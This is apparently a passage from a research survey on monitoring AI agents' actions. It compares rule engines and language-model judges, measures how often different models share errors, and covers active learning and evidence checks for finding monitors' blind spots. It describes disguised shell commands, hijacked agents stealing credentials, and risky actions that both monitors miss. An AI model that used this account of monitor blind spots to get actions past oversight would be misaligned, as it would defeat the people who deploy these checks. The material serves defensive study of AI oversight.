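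Labeling disputed cases could still fix a blind spot if the missed cases are similar enough to the disputed ones. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this by deliberately creating blind spots. In one task, a classifier had to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of comments. The first 100 labeled comments included 50 hateful ones, all aimed at Muslims. Eight active learning methods and random sampling then each chose another 1,000 comments to label, and Silcock and Löwe measured how much of the hate speech against other religious groups the final classifier found.

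The method closest to a committee, called BALD, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and selects the comments on which the results disagree most. The resulting classifier found 9% of the hate speech against the other groups, compared with 17% after random sampling. Selecting the comments the classifier was least certain about gave 2%. The best result, 55%, came from a method that selects comments unlike those already labeled, without using the classifier's predictions.

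BALD also found less of the hate speech against Muslims than random sampling did, 23% compared with 49%. Its classifier was therefore weaker for both groups, so these figures do not show that disagreement made the blind spot itself worse, but BALD did not close the gap either. In a second task, the program had to find rare world and sports news, and the first labels covered only world news. All eight methods recovered 86% to 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. Silcock and Löwe suggest that a few sports articles were enough because the classifier separated news topics so well.

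An unlisted table like `staff_copy` may resemble the sports articles, since a model trained on a few disputed copies of personnel tables could recognize others by their names. No amount of such training would help with `tmp_17`, because its name and the request look harmless. A developer who doesn't know which kind of gap remains could send reviewers some actions unlike anything already labeled, even when both monitors clear them. The choice of method matters, though, because another method based on distance from the labeled comments found only 16% of the hate speech against the other groups.

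### Paying people to find confident errors

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost distinguish between "known unknowns", where a model is unsure, and "unknown unknowns", where it is confident and wrong. They argue that query by committee and similar methods look for known unknowns. This is true of a committee whose members learned from the same labels. Adding a rule-based monitor can also reveal unknown unknowns, because it may flag an action that a learned monitor confidently clears. Comparing the two monitors misses only the confident errors that both make.

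Attenberg and colleagues instead paid members of the public to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents a page. For comparison, other people checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of the sampled ones. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the searchers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

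The errors also formed patterns, since a model trained on some of the searchers' finds could classify others like them. That model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and the reverse was also true, so the two methods had evidently found different weaknesses. However, this kind of search does not measure how common an error is in ordinary use, because people submit whatever errors they find.

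The same approach could test a pair of monitors by rewarding people for finding risky actions that both monitors clear. The reward needs careful design, because participants in an early version mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Attenberg and colleagues fixed this by making each kind of error a separate task. A developer testing monitors would also need trusted reviewers to confirm that each submitted action was risky.

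### Adding random samples

Random samples can include cases that the monitors don't flag and the people testing them don't suspect. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) shows how to combine random samples with selected cases. The program gives each case some probability p of being labeled, and each labeled case then counts 1/p times in training. A case with a 1% chance of selection therefore counts 100 times, to make up for the 99 similar cases that, on average, nobody labeled. The paper proves that if p never falls below a fixed minimum, the program eventually finds the best hypothesis available to it, even if none is perfect.

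Labeling only the disagreements sets p to zero for every agreement, so this guarantee does not apply. A developer could restore it by having people label all the disagreements and a random 1% of the agreements. At φ = 0.4, this adds about 980 reviews of cleared actions for every 100,000 actions, and the sample has only a 12% chance of including any of the 13 joint misses. Each joint miss in the sample counts 100 times. The estimated number of joint misses is therefore correct on average over many batches, but it is zero for most batches and about 100 for a few.

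The guarantee is also weak when the minimum is low. The proof allows the program to need up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary training, which is 20,000 times as many when p is 1%. In practice the number may be far lower, and the experiments by Beygelzimer and colleagues needed substantially fewer labels than ordinary training. But those programs chose p carefully for each case, which is harder to do from only two verdicts. For a pair of monitors, a small random sample can eventually reveal a blind spot that comes up often, but a rare one may need the kind of targeted search described above.

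### Disagreement as a source of data for safety classifiers

Recent work on safety classifiers gives some evidence that disputed examples are worth collecting. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Google's models create images that might break a written safety policy. A classifier and three model raters judged each image. An image counted as hard if the raters disagreed with each other or unanimously disagreed with the classifier. If the raters were still split after a debate, three stronger models decided the label; otherwise, the raters decided it. The classifier's prompt included the four stored images most similar to the one it had to judge, with their labels. The classifier itself wasn't retrained.

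The classifier missed 41.3% of 872 unsafe test images with the policy alone, 29.7% with examples from a pool of 350 regular images, and 24.5% with examples from a pool of only 50 hard ones. It missed about 45 fewer images with the hard examples than with the regular ones, although the margins of error overlap slightly. In a smaller test on 98 unsafe images, it missed 38 with four random examples, 38 with the most similar regular examples, and 27 with the most similar hard ones.

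The benefit varied with the models. Hard examples reduced the miss rate from 72.8% to 51.5% for Gemma, an open-weight Google model, but only from 72.6% to 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an older set of models produced the examples, the main classifier barely improved. Adding the written policy to the prompt helped more than any examples, cutting the main classifier's miss rate from 87.5% to 41.3%.

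The design can also miss errors that the classifier and the raters share. The three raters were separate calls to Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the main classifier, so they would probably share any misunderstanding of the policy. In one run, they all agreed with the classifier on 347 of 392 proposed images, so none of these entered the hard pool. For a dataset on security-related code review, *SeRe* (2026) also selected examples on which several models disagreed, but had people label them. Human labeling protects against wrong labels on the disputed examples, but the selection still leaves out examples that all the models get wrong.

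Retraining on difficult examples has brought smaller gains. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) had a safety classifier judge each training prompt four times and used the number of correct answers to identify difficult prompts. Adding copies of these prompts to the training data improved performance by 0.5%. Using them for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, lowered the overall score. The repeated judgments came from one model and the correct labels were already known, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a second monitor would have chosen better examples.

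Some developers do the opposite and discard disputed examples. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) keeps an example only if a majority of language-model judges agree on its label. It also drops any example labeled unsafe that the judges fail to recognize as unsafe. This is a sensible way to remove mislabeled examples from machine-written data, but it also removes correctly labeled unsafe examples that the judges miss. A new classifier would most need those examples to learn to catch what the judges cannot.

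## Measurements of shared errors among AI models

Some of the methods in the previous section accept a label when several language models agree on it. That is safe only if the models seldom make the same mistake. Researchers have recently measured how often models share mistakes on a large scale, using leaderboards that publish each model's answer to every test question.

### The same wrong answer

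Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. They measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would match 33% of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

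The 33% baseline could be too low if models favor certain options, such as the first, regardless of the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which gave a baseline of 31% for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 questions (67%) that both got wrong. Fifteen questions is a tiny sample, but *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used a similar baseline for models that interpret images and found match rates of 64% to 74%, against baselines of 26% to 27%.

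When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate overall, even if they came from different companies. The regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two HELM models, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points to this rate on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. One model sold by Google and another sold by Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

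These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often two monitors would miss the same action. They still weaken the earlier argument for having each monitor list the tables a command would read, because two language models would probably often make the same mistake and give the same list.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, a total of 82%. For two models that are right half the time, the total is 50%. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

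error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. In the earlier example with φ = 0.4, the monitors both caught 58 of 100 risky actions and both missed 13, so c_obs is 0.71. Their separate miss rates give a c_exp of 0.57, which makes the error consistency 0.33. φ and error consistency describe the same overlap on different scales, so their values aren't directly comparable.

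Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, made two further corrections. Their measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, so a model that gives an answer a probability of 51% counts as very similar to one that gives it 49%, even if their final choices differ. When there are only two possible verdicts and no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency, so only the correction for accuracy matters for monitors that just flag or clear an action.

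Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had more similar errors. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to be only a result of the best models failing just on the hardest questions.

Similarity between models also affects how they judge each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Judges gave higher scores to models with errors similar to their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge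 marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. A learned monitor built on the agent's own model could approve the agent's misjudgments for the same reason.

Even so, strong models often disagree. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that any two models with more than 60% accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions in one large test. A developer who compares two such models will have many disagreements to review, but still needs to know how many errors the models share.

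### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors with φ. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 human readers was counted as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the mean φ between two models' errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

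A formula from survey statistics converts φ into an effective number of votes. Give each judge a score of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose that every judge's score has the same variance σ². If k judges err independently, the variance of their average score is σ²/k. If each pair of judges has a correlation of φ, the variance is larger:

variance = (σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The effective number n is the number of independent judges whose average would vary this much, so σ²/n must equal the expression above. Solving for n gives

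n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine judges, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 for these judges, so even a hundred more with the same correlation would add less than half a vote. Two monitors with a φ of 0.4 count as 1.4 independent monitors.

The effective number does not predict how often every judge fails. The average judge was wrong on 32.5% of items, and 2.18 independent judges with that error rate would all fail on about 86 items in 1,000, compared with the observed 51. The effective number also does not depend on the error rate, so two poor monitors can have the same effective number as two excellent ones.

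Disagreement among the nine judges was still a useful sign of error. They were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items where they all gave the same answer, while the majority was wrong on 37% of the other 681. A person who reviewed every item with any disagreement would have seen about 90% of the majority's errors, but would have had to read 68% of the items.

Having three possible answers also exposed some of the shared errors. All the judges were wrong on the same 51 items, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them. On the other 22, their wrong answers differed, so a reviewer would have seen a disagreement. Nine monitors that could only flag or clear would have agreed on all 51, because each item would have had only one wrong answer.

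Disagreement among models can expose errors even when their majority vote is less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. To benefit from this, a reviewer would have to read every question on which even one model disagreed with the rest.

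Changing the instructions did little to make the judges more independent. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the labels, the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. For panels of ten human readers, Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the data set. This comparison favors people because the human majority defines the correct answer.

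Kohli also tested whether the judges failed together because some items were harder. The panel was right on 72% of items, 22 percentage points less than independent judges with the same error rates would have been. Item difficulty, measured by how much the human readers disagreed, explained only 6.8% of that gap. Yang found that difficulty played a larger role among agent actions, but measured it by other monitors' errors. Items that seem easy to people can apparently be hard for many models at once, so reviewers may not be able to predict which actions two learned monitors will both miss by judging which ones are tricky.

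### When the answer key is wrong

All these figures depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as making the same error. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 may be right, but it might also share the other models' mistakes.

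In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three model judges all differed from the human vote on 15.8% of comparisons, while 3.5% would be expected by chance. The study does not treat this as evidence of shared error, because each human vote came from a single user, who may have preferred the worse response.

Other checks suggest that bad answer keys are not the main cause of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious keys changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the six of 198 science questions on which four models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Two were not real errors, leaving four shared errors, or 2% of the questions. In one of these, all four models identified the right chemical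 but left out the same part of its name.

### Different companies, similar errors

Choosing models from different companies does not consistently make their errors more independent. Kohli found that the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.603), compared with about 0.44 for pairs from the same company. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops, the mean correlation was higher within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34). This panel of 21 was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its members.

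Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The judges had to choose the better of two responses in 1,133 cases. Their mean φ was 0.206, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Judges with the same prompt style were no more correlated than judges with different styles. Judges built on the same model were slightly less correlated than the rest on this data set, but more correlated on another.

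The strongest models shared the most errors. On 400 of these cases, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their mean φ was 0.56. The mean φ between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07. The table compares the panels.

| Panel | Mean φ | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
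| Five small models, two prompt styles each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The low φ between a strong monitor and a weak one is a misleading reason to pair them. Two strong judges that each err on 8% of cases, with a φ of 0.56, would both be wrong on about 48 of 1,000 cases and disagree on about 65. Suppose one were replaced with a small model that errs on 34% of cases, about the average that Hossain and colleagues found when small models compared the responses directly. With a φ of 0.07, both judges would be wrong on about 36 cases and they would disagree on about 348. The replacement would remove a quarter of the joint errors but give the reviewer more than five times as many disagreements to read.

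The three leading models did worse on 300 pairs of responses from a safety data set, a task closer to a monitor's work. They were right 71% of the time, and their mean φ was 0.60. High accuracy on general questions therefore doesn't guarantee that two strong models will judge safety well or catch each other's errors.

### Checking agreements against evidence

Comparing verdicts cannot reveal an error that every judge makes. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, instead test in advance whether a panel shares too many errors and, if so, check the claims it accepts against evidence. Their main panel consists of three small models that decide whether a short factual claim is true without looking anything up. The false claims came from true ones in which a number or a name had changed. Each set contained 300 true and 300 false claims, and the method works as follows:

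1. Use half the claims, with known answers, to measure how strongly the judges' false acceptances correlate and how often all three accept the same false claim.
2. Label the panel high-risk if the mean correlation is above 0.15, unanimous false acceptances are more than 1.5 times as common as independence predicts, and a statistical test gives less than a 5% probability that the excess is due to chance.
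3. On the remaining claims, reject whatever the majority rejects. If the panel is high-risk, give the same three judges a trusted reference for each claim that the majority accepts, and follow their new majority verdict.

The panel was high-risk for both kinds of false claim, with a φ of about 0.4 for each. Zhou and Lin repeated the test with ten random divisions of the claims. The table gives the average results for changed numbers, with 150 true and 150 false claims in each round.

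| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without references | 43% | 58% | 0 |
| Check only the disagreements | 20% | 76% | 140 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58% | 151 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 300 |

Checking disagreements caught every false claim that at least one judge had rejected, but missed the 20% that all three had accepted. JuryProbe caught those too, with only 11 more checks. For changed names, checking disagreements reduced false acceptances from 11.9% to 3.5%, and JuryProbe reduced them to zero.

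JuryProbe's main drawback in this test was that it rejected 42% of the true claims, because it never rechecks a rejection. Checking both the disagreements and the unanimous acceptances would avoid many of these rejections. Based on the figures for changed numbers, this would take about 211 checks and accept 76% of the true claims and none of the false ones. For agent actions, this would mean reviewing disagreements as before and also checking the actions that both monitors clear.

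The improvement comes from the evidence, since JuryProbe did exactly the same as a simpler policy that checks every accepted claim whenever the panel was high-risk. The measured correlation only determines whether to start checking. On a control set of self-contradictory claims, where the judges shared few errors, JuryProbe left checking off in all ten rounds. This avoided checks on about 28% of the claims, with false acceptances at 1.3% instead of 0.9%.

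Getting a trusted reference costs far more than running the models again. Zhou and Lin also tried a basic search tool on scientific claims. With it, false acceptances fell from 21% to about 2%, but the panel accepted only about 30% of the true claims, down from 60%. The decision to leave checking off can also become outdated. When a new kind of false claim replaced the self-contradictory ones, false acceptances were as high as 43%, so a developer would have to repeat the test regularly on newly labeled cases.

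The quality of the evidence given to models matters in medicine too. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that groups of three models all chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of radiology questions. When the models were given articles retrieved from a reference site, the figure was 6.5%. Explanations that clinicians had written for each question raised the average accuracy of 34 models from 73.5% to 94.1%, but the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote them.

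The method in JuryProbe would save much less work on ordinary agent traffic. Half of its test claims were false, and the panel accepted only about half of all claims. In the earlier example of 100,000 agent actions, both monitors clear more than 98,000, so checking all of those against evidence would be almost as much work as checking every action. The method is more practical for a narrow class of actions with a simple automatic check. For example, a program that searched every table for salary data before export could catch `tmp_17` without a person having to open each table.

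### A second model or a set of rules

Most of these studies compare language models with each other on questions or short texts. They are good evidence that a second learned monitor will share many of the first one's errors, especially if both are strong models. They are much weaker evidence about rule-based monitors, which miss an action when no rule covers it, whereas a learned monitor might miss one because it mistook a user's remark for permission.

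A few results suggest that assessors of different kinds share fewer errors than assessors of the same kind. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and models to identify fake images of legal evidence. The correlation between two models was 0.66 to 0.84, while the correlation between people and a model was 0.26 to 0.34. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based checker found 71% of deliberately inserted faults and a majority of model judges found 87%. Together they found 97%, about what would be expected if their misses were independent. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards, three of them not learned, and could not show that any pair was more diverse than its baseline.

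Monitors that rely on the same information can miss the same action, even if they use different methods. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) tested twelve small models that approved payments using different records, such as the invoice or the company's own list of suppliers. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), whenever someone could reliably fool several monitors, those monitors relied on the same source. A policy that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best policy that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

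A developer choosing between adding a second model and adding a set of rules needs to know how often each would miss the same actions as the existing learned monitor. In the earlier example, the learned monitor misses 15 of 100 risky actions and the rules miss 40. If a second learned monitor also missed 15, and its misses correlated with the first's at the φ of 0.56 found for leading models, both would miss about 9 of the same actions. The rules and the learned monitor would both miss only 6 if their misses were independent. Adding the rules would leave fewer missed actions than adding the second model as long as the φ between the rules' misses and the learned monitor's is below about 0.19.

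## Tests of rules and learned monitors on the same agent actions

Counting the misses that a learned monitor shares with a set of rules requires running both on the same agent actions, which few researchers have done. The most detailed tests come from Yang, whose *AgentTrust* (May 2026) describes a rule engine and a language-model judge that check proposed actions before they run.

The rule engine rewrites disguised shell commands in plain form before applying its 170 rules. For example, a command might assemble `rm`, which deletes files, from separate letters. The judge is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with a short prompt. Each monitor returns "allow", "warn", "review" or "block". An action runs after "allow" or "warn" and waits after "review" or "block".

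Yang used two collections of actions. The first has 300 actions (133 "allow", 38 "warn" and 129 "block"), which Yang labeled using a written rubric based on whether the effect can be undone, how far it reaches, and whether passwords or keys are involved. The second has 630 actions (188 "allow", 98 "warn" and 344 "block"), including about 95 disguised commands.

In the table, a false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on an action labeled "allow". A miss is "allow" or "warn" on an action labeled "block". The last row is for a combined monitor that immediately blocks any action the rules block and otherwise uses the stricter of the two verdicts.

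| Monitor | Collection | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 300 | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge | 300 | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Stricter verdict | 300 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Rules | 630 | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Judge | 630 | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Stricter verdict | 630 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

A second paper, also titled *AgentTrust* (Yang, June 2026), describes this combination as a failure that cut accuracy to 88.0% and raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0% on the 300 actions. On the 630 actions, it cut misses from 6.4% to 0.3% and raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%, a tradeoff many developers would accept.

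The combination's lower accuracy is also less serious than it looks. In the larger collection, it gave the right verdict on 31 fewer actions than the rules did, but flagged only 5 more harmless actions. At least 26 of the lost verdicts must therefore be on actions labeled "warn", which the judge raised to "review" or "block". A person would have had to look at some moderately risky actions that Yang would have let run with a warning. Yang attributes the lower accuracy to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones, but this collection has almost twice as many dangerous actions as safe ones.

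### Working out the four outcomes

Published tests usually give each monitor's error rates and sometimes those of the two combined, but rarely the number of actions on which both were wrong. Yang's rates are detailed enough to calculate that number. The combination misses a dangerous action only when both monitors miss it, and it missed 0.3% of the 344 dangerous actions, which is one action. The rules missed 22 and the judge missed 6, so the rules missed 21 that the judge caught, and the judge missed 5 that the rules caught. The other counts can be calculated the same way.

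| Verdicts | Dangerous (300) | Harmless (300) | Dangerous (630) | Harmless (630) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 120 | 1 | 317 | 1 |
| Only the judge flags | 6 | 9 | 21 | 5 |
| Only the rules flag | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Both clear | 1 | 121 | 1 | 179 |

These counts assume that the judge gave the same verdicts when it ran alone and in combination, which its provider does not guarantee. They also leave out the "warn" actions.

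Of the dangerous actions in the larger collection, 27 got past at least one monitor. The monitors disagreed on 26 of these and both missed the other, so a careful reviewer of disagreements would have had a chance to stop all but one. If the misses were independent, we would expect 0.4 joint misses. The one observed is consistent with independence, but a single case is far too few to establish it.

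The result also overstates how well the rules work, because this collection had already been used to find missing rules. Each added rule removed a miss, and the learned monitor may have missed some of those actions too.

The disagreements would be much less useful at a realistic base rate. The monitors disagreed on 7.6% of the dangerous actions and 4.3% of the harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer would read more than 500 disagreements to find one dangerous action. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than this test, though, because Yang deliberately included harmless actions that resemble dangerous ones.

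The prompt can matter as much as the model. Yang also ran DeepSeek-V3 through NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit designed mainly for chatbots, and it flagged 98.4% of the harmless actions in the larger collection. Pairing that monitor with the rules would send nearly every harmless action to a person for review.

### Letting only a confident judge escalate

In the June paper's design, the judge gives a confidence score with its verdict. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, it can make the rules' verdict stricter, but never milder. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, this combination reached 98.3% accuracy on the 630 actions. It missed 0.9% of the dangerous ones and falsely flagged 2.1% of the harmless ones, no more than the rules alone.

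On this collection, Sonnet alone missed 27 dangerous actions, and the rules alone missed 21 in this run. The combination missed only 3, so the two shared at most 3 misses. This is the best evidence in either paper that a rule engine and a model can each catch dangerous actions the other misses.

The better model accounts for part of the improvement over the earlier combination, which Yang attributes to the threshold. Sonnet falsely flagged 2 harmless actions, and the rules flagged 4. Even without a threshold, taking the stricter verdict would have produced at most 6 false alarms (3.2%), compared with 9 (4.8%) for DeepSeek-V3. The threshold probably matters more for GPT-5.5, which flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions when used alone. Yang set the thresholds by hand and reports the best result for each collection, so a new deployment may do worse.

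The threshold also keeps some disagreements from people who might have wanted to see them. When the judge flags an action with low confidence, the rules' verdict stands, so an action that the rules allow runs without human review. A developer with enough reviewers could send them these cases instead.

In May, Yang had tried a different restriction, consulting the judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". A pilot on the 300 actions kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the extra false alarms. The judge never received actions that the rules allowed outright, so the rules must have given a warning on most of the dangerous actions that they let through and the judge caught, information that a system loses if it treats warnings as approval.

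### Fixed signatures and intentions

The June paper divides dangerous actions into two types. A fixed-signature threat contains text that almost never appears in harmless work, such as a command to delete every file on a computer or a private key pasted into a program. A rule can look for that text. An intent-dependent threat looks like ordinary work but is dangerous because of where the data goes, what it contains or why the agent wants it. For example, a rule that permits uploads to the company's approved storage would let an agent upload stolen passwords there as well as a build file.

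To test the distinction, Yang assembled 189 new actions, 52% of them intent-dependent. A second person labeled them without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The rules' 52.9% miss rate reported earlier comes from this collection. They also falsely flagged 22.4% of the harmless actions and gave the right verdict on 48.1% of all actions. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right on 83.6% to 85.2%, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 75.7%, and DeepSeek on 69.8%. Yang concludes that stronger models reduce false alarms without catching many more dangers. Haiku's results do not fit this, since it raised no false alarms but missed 11.5% of the dangerous actions, compared with Sonnet's 2.3%.

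Yang then wrote more rules for cloud services and software deployment, using separate development examples, and tested them on the same 189 actions.

| Category | Yang's type | Rules | With added rules | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and persistence | Fixed signature | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Files and configuration | Mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud permissions and secrets | Mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
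| Outgoing network traffic | Intent | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Software deployment | Intent | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software packages | Intent | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring and harmless look-alikes | Intent | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | Intent | 29% | 29% | 86% |

Yang takes this as proof that rules cannot handle intent-dependent threats, no matter how many rules are added. But the added rules raised scores by 13 points on network traffic and 12 on deployment, though they made no difference in the other three intent-dependent categories. Either the two categories that improved include threats with recognizable text, or rules can sometimes detect clues to intent. The categories are also small. The database scores are consistent with as few as seven actions, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence for Yang's claim.

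The distinction still helps in deciding where to put effort. The added rules reduced misses from 52.9% to 33.3% without increasing false alarms, so some of the original misses were due to gaps in the rule list.

The design that worked on the 630 actions was only about 78% accurate here, compared with about 85% for the judge alone, because the judge could not overrule the rules' many false alarms. Yang recommends relying mainly on the judge when actions differ from those the rules were written for. A sudden rise in disagreements could alert a developer that the agent's actions have changed in this way, but it would not show which monitor had become unreliable.

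### Which monitor to believe

The rates for the 189 actions are consistent with 87 dangerous and 58 harmless actions, with the rest labeled as moderate risks. The rules missed 46 of the dangerous actions and Sonnet missed 2, so Sonnet alone must have flagged at least 44 dangerous actions. It flagged no harmless ones. The rules alone flagged 13 harmless actions and at most 2 dangerous ones. On this collection, a reviewer who sided with Sonnet in every disagreement would have made at most 2 mistakes.

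This will not hold for every kind of threat. As the earlier likelihood ratios showed, a lone flag from a narrow rule can be strong evidence. This suggests that the response should depend on both which monitor flagged the action and the type of threat.

| Who flags | Text matches a known danger | Danger depends on intent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rules | The model may have accepted a bad excuse. Stop the action and review it. | The rule has probably caught a harmless look-alike. Check the user's request. |
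| Only the learned monitor | A rule is missing, or the command is disguised. Review it and consider a new rule. | The model may have recognized misuse, or may lack context that makes the action safe. Check the destination, the data and the request. |

The second explanation in the last cell was common in the May tests. DeepSeek-V3 flagged routine work such as copying files to a staging server, which developers use for trials. Yang suggests that information about the project's policies and environments could prevent some of these false alarms. A reviewer would need the same information to settle the disagreement.

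*Claw-Eval* (2026) compares a hybrid pipeline with a language-model judge that had no access to the agent's steps. Two people independently reviewed all 27 cases that only the hybrid had flagged, without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the hybrid on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 robustness cases. Because the judge lacked evidence it needed, the result is little evidence of how a well-informed judge would perform, but it does show that a reviewer who always trusts the model can go badly wrong.

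In other disagreements, the rules use information that the model lacks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's calls against formal rules and stops any call whose effect the rules cannot determine. In simulated customer-service conversations, a language-model judge flagged 182 calls that the rules had allowed. In the largest group, the rules had a matching record of the customer's confirmation, but the judge read only the dialogue and judged that the customer had not agreed. In a second group, the rules relied on trusted records that the judge never received, such as a record of a trip abroad that justified turning on roaming.

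The remaining flags were for behavior outside the formal rules, such as handing a customer to a human agent too early, and some were for matters the company's policy did not cover. A reviewer who sees only the two verdicts cannot tell these cases apart. Each monitor should therefore report the facts behind its verdict, including any record the other monitor did not have.

### Where both monitors miss

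In October, Yang measured shared misses directly by running one set of rules and four language-model judges on the same agent actions. The median correlation (φ) between two judges' misses was 0.43, counting a referral to a person as a miss. Two judges were worth only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent monitors. In the pooled data, the rules and a judge shared fewer misses than two judges did, although some of the margins of error overlap.

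The advantage shrank on a collection from another source, where every monitor missed most of the cases. There, the pairs that included the rules were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang also found that changing how referrals are scored reversed five of the study's conclusions. Comparisons between pairs of monitors can therefore depend on whether "caught" means that the system blocked the action or asked a person.

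Some actions are impossible to judge from the command alone. `kubectl get secret` displays passwords and keys stored in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. An engineer might ask an agent to run it to help fix a failing program, while a hijacked agent might run the same command to steal credentials.

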